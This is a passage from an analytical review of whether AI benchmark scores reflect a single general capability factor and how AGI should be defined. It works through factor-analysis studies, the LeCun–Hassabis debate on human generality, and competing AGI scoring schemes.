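Creativity scores illustrate the risk. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), one creativity factor accounts for 81.5 percent of the variance in 83 models' scores across six domains. It still accounts for 76.8 percent after controlling for fluid reasoning, which suggests that the factor isn't just fluid reasoning. But none of the three checks on the factor adjusts for release date, and six otherwise unrelated abilities with the trend in the example would produce a factor that accounts for 83 percent of the variance.

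Subtracting the trend can also remove too much. If one underlying ability improved between 2024 and 2026 and raised scores in both coding and translation, the subtraction would remove that improvement. The adjusted scores show only whether, among models of about the same age, those that do better on one task tend to do better on others.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this on a leaderboard from July 2026. Across 96 configurations (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the first principal component captured 79.4 percent of the variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks had in common by 14.9 percentage points. Before the analysis, Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, and so reported the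 prediction as a failure.

Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu checked whether these four measured something the other eight did not, but they formed no separate factor. Zhu then withheld one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. Several factors did slightly better than one general index under the methods that predicted best, but the single index did better under methods based on decision trees. A single number may therefore leave out some useful information even when a standard test finds only one factor.

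The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu used a strict rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than almost any that random data would produce. Maimon and colleagues used a looser rule and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

### The rise and fall of *G*

Krakauer used a smaller set of models but followed them over time. He calls the first principal component of AI scores *G*, capitalized to distinguish it from the human *g* factor. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For these models, *G* accounted for 90 percent of the variance in scores.

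He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. With the trend removed, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and *G* still captured 77 percent of the remaining variance. Five unrelated abilities would give about 20 percent, so shared progress can't explain most of this factor. A straight line may leave some of the trend in the data, though, if progress sped up or slowed down.

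Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and used four of the benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Period | Models | Variance captured by *G* |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, *G* was strongest when every developer was improving models in the same way, with larger networks and more data. It weakened when developers began to specialise, some in models that reason at length before answering and others in models that use tools such as code interpreters. He concludes that AI is becoming more like Minsky's society of mind than a single general intelligence.

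The fall to 64 percent is weak evidence for this, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer warns that with four models and four benchmarks he couldn't test whether a second factor was real. In every analysis with enough models for the test, only one factor passed.

He puts more weight on a fall from 92 to 77 percent between the two middle periods, on all five benchmarks. He regards this fall as a real divergence because models released within a few months of each other share little trend. But each figure comes from seven models. If all five benchmarks correlated equally, the two figures would correspond to correlations of 0.9 and 0.71. With so few models, the 95 percent confidence interval around a single correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.46 to 0.99, so the difference could easily be chance.

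Another possible explanation is that the benchmarks had become too easy. When most models get nearly full marks, a benchmark barely distinguishes between them, and its correlations with other benchmarks fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer notes that such a benchmark is useless for finding factors, and top scores on all his benchmarks were rising.

When Krakauer also removed *G* from the scores, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming, but most other correlations were now negative. He infers that gains in one ability come at the expense of another.

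Much of that pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing *G*. Krakauer's five benchmarks had almost equal weights in *G*, so removing *G* is close to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. The remainders for each model then add up to about zero, so a model that is relatively strong on one benchmark must be relatively weak on others. If the five remainders vary equally, their correlations must average −0.25, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The two pairs that stayed positive may be real groups of abilities, but the negative correlations aren't evidence that improving one ability harms another.

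Zhu's 79.4 percent comes from models available nearly two years after Krakauer's last period began, so the general factor was still large in July 2026. This doesn't rule out a decline, because the benchmarks are different and Zhu's figure includes the shared trend.

### Is the factor just model size?

Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and Kearns criticizes researchers for setting out to measure a capability and measuring size instead.

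Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the puzzles shared, and model size accounted for 47 percent of the variation in that factor. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48.

A correlation of 0.48 is still about as high as the average for human tests. In all three studies that adjusted for date or size, the general factor became weaker but did not disappear:

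| Study | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | Variance captured by the first principal component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Kearns then proposed a different statistical model, in which size influences each of five abilities and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. Two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 percent of the common variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion created by leaving out size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced nearly the same split, 41 and 37 percent. The dominant factor therefore seems to have disappeared because of the curve, with size contributing little.

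These factors were also allowed to correlate with each other. As Thurstone's rotations showed, a general factor can disappear from the loadings but remain as a correlation between the other factors. Kearns's model did predict scores on withheld puzzles with a smaller average error than a method based on principal components, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Even if size explained the whole factor, there could still be a general ability. Extra parameters might strengthen one capacity that every task uses, or they might make room for thousands of separate skills, as in Thomson's model. Larger models would do better at everything in both cases. The link between brain size and *g* in people could also be explained in either way.

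### Deep and contingent worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only increase that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each must be improved separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities.

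AlphaGo, which could only play Go, fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world better, because training on ordinary web text let them outperform specialised programs at many language tasks.

Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind Epoch's index. The first component captured about half the variance and gave positive weights to the benchmarks. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave high weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague recognised the pattern and told him, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

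Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at carrying out programming tasks by itself. If there were only one ability to improve, this work should have made Claude equally outstanding at advanced mathematics, and at that time it had not. Epoch AI therefore counts the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world. A small specialised component is also compatible with a general ability that explains most of the variation in scores.

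Anthropic's models have since caught up in mathematics, as Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem shows. This could also have happened in either world, because Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly, or Claude's general ability may have grown enough to make up for less specialised training.

Burnham thinks heavy spending on specialised training data is better evidence for the contingent world, since developers would have less reason to buy practice tasks for each industry if improvement in one field carried over to the rest. But the practice might carry over very well, in which case developers could also be buying it in a deep world. He proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and seeing whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so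 they can't be sure what would be unusual for it.

For a more direct test, a developer could train one copy of a model intensively on a single subject, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on subjects with no obvious connection to it. In the deep world, the trained copy would improve at all of them, while in the contingent world it would improve only at the subject it had practised. A result in between would suggest that abilities help each other grow, as in the theory of van der Maas and colleagues. This experiment would isolate the effect of the training, which is not possible with existing scores alone.

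In the contingent world, models can keep getting better at everything only as long as companies pay for each improvement separately.

### Scales that don't depend on other models

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues defined 18 abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. These include reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of several sciences. For each ability in their system, ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels), experts developed a scale for rating how much of it a question demands. A model's results at each level of demand then show how much of that ability it has.

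The ADeLe Team gives two reasons why factor analysis suits AI less well than people. First, the structure of human abilities is stable, whereas the population of models changes every few months. Second, psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests, while many studies of AI use a narrow set. Factor analysis also misses an ability that every model has or that every model lacks, like colour vision in Kovacs and Conway's example.

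The team also criticises Epoch's index because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's score can shift when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model. The demand scales avoid this problem because a question's difficulty is based on a description of the question, not on how many models fail it.

The demands of a question also predict fairly well whether a model will answer it correctly. The researchers tested this on 15 models, including on kinds of task that the predictor had not seen. On those unseen tasks, the predictor gave a question that the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong in 73 to 85 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50 percent.

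Models could have only one to three underlying abilities and still perform unevenly, although the ADeLe Team considers these two claims inconsistent. If every model is good at recalling facts and bad at reading diagrams, their performance is uneven by human standards, but this shared unevenness doesn't affect the correlations between their scores. The 18 scales also don't show that there are 18 separate abilities, because the researchers chose the list, and a model that ranks high on one scale may usually rank high on the others.

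### Adding people to the index

A general factor among models doesn't put people and models on the same scale, just as a general factor within each of two bird species doesn't rank one species against the other. Most people do almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of the ARC tests but little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern, so a single number for each test-taker can't reproduce both results.

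In August 2026, an extension of Epoch's index replaced the single capability with four and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four capabilities are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability to carry out long tasks, and performance on older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A version that required every capability at once, as Kovacs and Conway's theory does across domains, did not produce stable results.

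The four scales are uncertain. Only 6 percent of the possible scores existed, and at first the calculation produced different scales on different runs. The results stabilized only with extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a series is usually better than the last. Even then, four in ten runs placed the human groups differently on the scale for long tasks.

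How people and machines ranked depended on the scale. The best models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, though the benchmarks for that scale reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. In fluid intelligence, the best models were probably above the average person but below experts. GPT-6.2 Astra has since nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define the fluid intelligence scale, so experts may no longer lead.

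## Are human beings general? LeCun, Hassabis and the case for specialisation (2025 to 2026)

Most definitions of AGI take human ability as the standard of generality. Yann LeCun, who won computer science's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a mistake. He told a Paris audience in February 2025 that human intelligence is "actually quite specialized" and that AGI is therefore a misnomer. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* (2025) has a transcript.

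In December 2025 LeCun went further and called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) quotes both men at length.

LeCun thinks our feeling of being general is an illusion. He says people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is good at some things and bad at others. His main example is chess. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player means considering about 1.5 million sequences. He says "we suck" at chess because we don't have the memory to search these sequences as computers can.

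Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that, because of the No Free Lunch theorems, any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation. He also used the chess example to support his own view, saying that the champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

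Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't fully support his argument, because a system that can carry out any computation can't necessarily learn everything. A home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine. It can run a chess program that somebody has written, but it can't learn chess unless somebody writes a learning program for it.

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues gave a different reply in February 2026. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but argue that it would hardly matter if they were, because people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Kelly had objected to universal computation on the same grounds. If a chess engine examines a million positions per second, a person doing the same calculations by hand at one position per minute would need almost two years, without sleep, to match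 one second of the engine's work. In his reply to Hassabis, LeCun granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything computable, but only very inefficiently. He called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary.

Human inventions are better evidence for Hassabis's view. Nobody programmed people to do calculus or build aircraft, and neither skill helped their ancestors survive. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even the best human specialists fall short. They say Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since a programmer can easily write a program that beats him. But generality, in the sense of breadth, is about how many things people can do, and chess is still one of them even if programs play it better.

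They also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people. People have extended their range here too, by building sonar, and some blind people learn to detect objects by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo. Much of this range belongs to humanity as a whole, though, since no individual could design a 747 alone.

### Counting what a brain can compute

LeCun also gave a mathematical argument in an episode of Lex Fridman's Artificial Intelligence Podcast released on 31 August 2019. Suppose the eye sends the brain a million signals, each either on or off. To recognise a pattern, such as a face, the brain must answer yes to some combinations of signals and no to the rest. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination is a Boolean function. LeCun points out that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, and concludes that people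 are extremely specialised.

With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations. Each can have either answer, so the number of functions is 2 to the power 2ⁿ:

| Yes-or-no inputs | Answers needed to define one function | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 to the power 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A person can sometimes compute any function in a set, even when the set is huge. There are far more functions of ten binary inputs than atoms in the universe, but a person could write the 1,024 answers for any one of them in a notebook and look them up.

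Each additional input doubles the length of the list. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells. If each could store 32 bits, the brain could hold the answers to any function of 51 inputs, but not of 52. With a million inputs, as LeCun says, it could compute almost none of the possible functions.

The same is true of every possible machine. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could hold a full table of answers for at most 265 binary inputs. A black-and-white picture of 17 by 17 pixels has 289, so even that computer could carry out almost none of the possible ways of sorting such pictures into two groups. No person or machine is general if generality means covering most functions, but that doesn't make people narrow in the ordinary sense.

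Nearly all the functions that a brain cannot compute have no pattern, as with the problems in the No Free Lunch theorems, and nobody would want to compute them. A library with every book ever written would lack almost all possible books, but nobody would call it specialist, because most possible books are gibberish. LeCun's chess example is more relevant than his counting argument, because chess has patterns and people care about it.

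### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research. They require a definition to be feasible (it describes something that could exist), internally consistent (it uses the word "general" only for something that is general) and assessable (it gives researchers a way to measure progress).

They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything important, or only what people can do. All the definitions they examine fail at least one test. Besides those from earlier debates, they include one that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2024:

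| Proposed by | Definition, in brief | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Inconsistent, because human cognition isn't general |
| Hassabis | Does almost any cognitive task people can do | Inconsistent, and leaves out physical tasks |
| Chollet | Acquires skills efficiently over a range of tasks | Inconsistent, because he calls human generality limited |
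| Legg and Hutter | Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Morris and colleagues | Combines broad generality with high performance | Not feasible with finite resources |
| OpenAI | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not assessable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

The paper's table includes OpenAI's wording twice. The first entry credits it to Morris and colleagues and labels it inconsistent, while the second labels it impossible to assess. The misattribution may have happened because Morris and colleagues discuss OpenAI's definition in their own paper. A definition can have both faults, but a reader could easily think the two entries are different definitions.

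The charge of inconsistency depends on taking "general" to mean "universal". A general hospital treats many illnesses, and it can still be called general if it sends some patients elsewhere. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about words. They answer that a field's name for its goal affects what researchers build, and that treating people as the model of generality encourages researchers to imitate people. That worry about the goal is reasonable, but it doesn't make the definitions inconsistent.

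Their third test is more useful. If AGI means being able to learn, testers can give a system an unfamiliar task and time how long it takes to learn it. Defining AGI as being able to do everything on a list makes it harder to test, because testers need the whole list and new kinds of work keep appearing.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". An SAI must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills.

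This is close to what Hassabis means by general, since he also judges a system by what it could learn. He would surely call a machine general if it could learn to beat people at any human task. Goldfeder and colleagues would not, because there would still be things the machine couldn't learn.

SAI is also a more ambitious goal than AGI as Hassabis defines it. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis wants a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the best scientists and artists. An SAI would have to surpass people, including at physical tasks. But it would be easier to achieve in one respect, because it could acquire each skill when needed instead of having them all at once.

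Being able to learn any task is easier than already being able to do every task, but how much easier depends on how long the system may take to learn, and the definition sets no limit. The requirement is fairly weak if the system can spend ten years on each task, but if it has only one minute, the requirement is almost the same as being able to do everything already, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider infeasible.

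Speed is also harder to measure than they suggest. Suppose one robot learns to fold shirts in an hour and another takes a week, but the first has already spent a year folding trousers. By speed alone, the first robot is far ahead. Chollet's definition avoids this problem by accounting for prior knowledge and experience. A tester would also have to decide which tasks to time and how much each should count. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside human reach to those with "utility" but leave others to define it, so their measure depends on a value judgement, as does OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work".

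The two sides also agree on much of what today's systems lack. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said AI still needed to learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. These abilities would all help a system adapt quickly. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, whereas LeCun wanted a completely different approach from language models.

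### Do specialists win?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists beat generalists in nature, in markets and in machine learning. An organism that can live in many places is seldom the best adapted to any of them, and customers drop products that do a job worse than a rival. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes because its designers concentrated on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

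Like Kelly's point about the Swiss Army knife, this holds when skills compete for fixed resources. But practice at one task can also improve performance at another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when tasks share a structure, but they also warn of "negative transfer", where learning one task makes a system worse at another.

Suppose ten tasks each have 20 units of practice material, and each unit helps with every other task as much as 0.3 units of that task's own material. A specialist in one task learns from 20 units. A generalist gets the equivalent of 20 + 0.3 × 180 = 74 units for every task, if it is large enough to learn from all the material. If each unit from another task instead cancels out 0.05 units, the generalist gets the equivalent of only 20 − 0.05 × 180 = 11. Breadth therefore helps most when tasks are related and practice material for each is scarce.

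A model from LeCun's research programme shows the benefit. In June 2025, researchers at Meta, where he then worked, presented V-JEPA 2, which had been trained on more than a million hours of internet video. According to the abstract that Language Log reproduces, it predicted people's next actions in kitchen videos better than earlier task-specific models. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could control robot arms in two laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, though it had not been trained on data from those laboratories or for that specific task.

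General models have also overtaken specialised ones in programming and mathematics. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, an OpenAI system that used hand-designed contest strategies finished around the middle of the field. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its later, general-purpose model o3 would have won a gold medal on the same problems without those strategies. Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, taking up to three days on some problems. A year later, a version of its general Gemini model reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit.

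The general models in these comparisons were newer and had more training, so a specialist built with the same effort might have done even better. But the results show that a narrower system doesn't automatically win, and that progress in general models can make a specialist obsolete within a year.

Specialists remain ahead in chess. When o3 won a chess tournament for language models in August 2025, Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. His own rating is above 2,800, and the best engines are above 3,500. This fits the calculation about practice material, because a chess engine can generate as much of it as its developers want by playing against itself, so training on text about history or law would help it little.

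Purpose-built models also lead in forecasting the weather and predicting protein structures, but they have been getting broader within their fields. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, covers DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules as well as proteins, and it predicted how these molecules bind to proteins better than tools made for each type of binding. Microsoft trained its Aurora model on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to forecast air quality, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. It did better than established forecasting systems at all three. The best specialised models may therefore be those that cover a fairly broad range of tasks within their field.

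Goldfeder and colleagues say that a single system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different questions to different parts of its network, as many large models already do. This exception makes their claim hard to test, because if every successful generalist counts as a collection of specialists, no result could show that specialisation is the worse approach.

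### Language models and the physical world

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that language models are a poor basis for adaptable AI, because errors build up as a model writes. If each word has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* words are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would write 1,000 words without a mistake 37 percent of the time, and 10,000 words about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that a model can't correct them. Models that reason at length can check their work and try again, which is how they now complete long proofs and programs.

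LeCun also judges intelligence by how a system copes with something new. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026), he cites a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know", and denies that current language models have this ability. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently, which counts against his claim, although those games had fixed rules.

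His case is stronger for the physical world. LeCun left Meta after 12 years and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, which builds "world models" (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). These models learn to predict what will happen next, including the results of an action, so that a machine can plan. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video and data from industrial sensors. He said this was why there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

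He doesn't expect video generators to solve the problem, because most details of a scene, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable, and a program that has to predict every pixel must invent them. V-JEPA instead predicts a simplified description of the scene that leaves such details out. LeCun said V-JEPA models could already flag physically impossible events in a video.

In the same talk he compared the amount of data used to train a language model with the amount a small child takes in through the eyes. He repeated the comparison in an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) covered in November. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-like pieces. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about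 2 megabytes per second, which gives 115 terabytes. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while text contains centuries of other people's conclusions. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data, and they still learn to reason about objects and causes, with the help of touch, hearing and movement. The leading models learn from images as well as text, so a limit on text alone wouldn't apply to them directly. Machines may still need experience of the physical world to act in it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued similarly that, in science, AI should build physical intuition in simulated environments before it derives formulas.

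Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot company Unitree, described the same weakness as LeCun in August 2026, when he said that the biggest bottleneck for AI in robots was that it didn't generalise well enough, according to 上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). This supports LeCun's view of the physical world more than his view of specialisation. He says that machines can't do what a ten-year-old can, but a ten-year-old can cope with almost any household job, which is much of what other people mean by general. Even a robot that only folded laundry would have to deal with clothes, tables and rooms it had never seen.

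## Uneven abilities and the claims that AGI has arrived (2023 to 2026)

A machine that can prove theorems but can't fold laundry is hard to place on a line from narrow AI to AGI. To score such systems, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid in November 2023 that separates how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them. They rated ChatGPT an "emerging" AGI, which means it is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" AGI would match at least half of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. The "expert" and "virtuoso" levels require matching 90 and 99 percent of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system would outperform everyone.

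The grid allows for uneven ability, because a competent AGI could be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. But it includes no list of tasks, so two people could put the same system at different levels.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It lists ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, worth 10 points each, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. Graders set tasks adapted from human tests, such as repeating a rhythm, working out which flat pattern won't fold into a cube, or recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

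| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model could store new memories. Developers work around this by letting a model reread a long record of earlier work, and they make up for unreliable recall by giving it a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. They think rereading is too inefficient and takes too much computation for tasks that build on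 weeks of experience.

Each ability is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proved a famous conjecture would gain no points for it. The total therefore measures how much of the human range a system covers, not how far it exceeds people. The standard is also higher than the definition suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short of it too.

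*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the method because psychologists had settled on the abilities before anyone argued about AGI, so a system can't pass by excelling at a few favourable tasks. But the paper objects that the definition doesn't settle whether a system that only answers when prompted qualifies.

### One profile, three verdicts

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 percent for speed and 0 percent for storing memories would gain 9 points for speed, although it is doubtful whether a system that retains nothing is generally intelligent. Different weights change GPT-5's result moderately. Its average rises from 57 to 66 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count double, and falls to 49 percent if working memory, memory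 storage and speed count double instead.

The way of averaging matters much more. In an ordinary average, full marks for one ability make up for a zero in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root, so weaknesses cost more and a single zero brings the result to zero. The minimum counts only the weakest ability. Applied to the published scores, and to two imaginary systems, they give these results:

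| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for storing memories | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| A system with 50% for every ability | 50% | 50% | 50% |

By the ordinary average, GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI and ahead of the balanced system in the last row. On the other two measures it scores zero, the same as GPT-4, even though it equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities. A modest memory would raise GPT-5's average by 3 points and its geometric mean by 54.

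Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an ordinary average rewards specialists and that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. Fourati uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, and so replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. The result for GPT-5, from a slightly earlier set of scores, is 16 percent. But the choice of one millionth is arbitrary and affects the result. With the scores above, one millionth gives 15 percent, one thousandth gives 31 percent and one hundredth gives 39 percent, although the differences between these replacements are too small to measure with any memory test.

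GPT-5 scores 24 percent on Fourati's preferred measure, which combines a range of averages, from the arithmetic mean to one stricter than the geometric mean. Fourati cites GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10 and 18 percent, as support for the measure. This support is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved can't be compared directly with a percentage of human ability.

The right way to average scores across abilities depends on how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower. That comparison fits using the lowest score better than using the average, as they do, and they warn that a system with 90 points and no memory would be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the score for each ability.

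A human case suggests that the minimum is too strict. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. His IQ afterwards was 112, and he could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he could not live independently. Losing one ability made some tasks nearly impossible for him and barely affected others, so the best way to average abilities depends on what one wants a system to do.

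### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that human ability is a sound standard. The standard shifts, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. They also consider it unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so they ask why apes aren't the standard.

However, people changed their minds about chess partly because they learned something. Many people had assumed that playing chess well required wide abilities, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. There is also a practical reason to compare machines with people rather than apes, because employers and governments want to know whether machines can do people's work. This justifies the comparison without making people the measure of all intelligence.

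A deeper objection is that general intelligence may not be one thing. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it has nothing obvious in common with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving sight out of the definition excludes a large part of human thought, but a definition that includes it may just be a list of separate abilities that somebody has grouped together.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes AI systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider points out that such systems might surpass us without first resembling us, so anyone waiting for a humanlike AI as a warning could miss superintelligence when it arrives. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the typical human pattern "familiar intelligence" and the AI pattern "strange intelligence". A system can be strange in what it does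 well and badly, in how it works inside, or both.

Their main example is the image classifier, which labels pictures. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no change, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Critics such as Gary Marcus took these failures as proof that the programs had learned nothing deep. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that the programs use an alien method that fails in different cases from ours. People also make visual errors, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody treats those as evidence against human intelligence.

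Because a system's abilities can be uneven, a bizarre error doesn't prove that it lacks great general ability, nor does a high score on one kind of test prove that it has broad ability.

The point about errors holds only for isolated mistakes. If a system keeps failing at one kind of task, that is direct evidence of a gap, and the pattern of its failures may help testers predict where else it will fail. The point about high scores also needs qualifying, because a language model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on another. Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, but those correlations are little help in predicting performance on tasks unlike any benchmark, such as running a shop.

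### Easy questions that models get wrong

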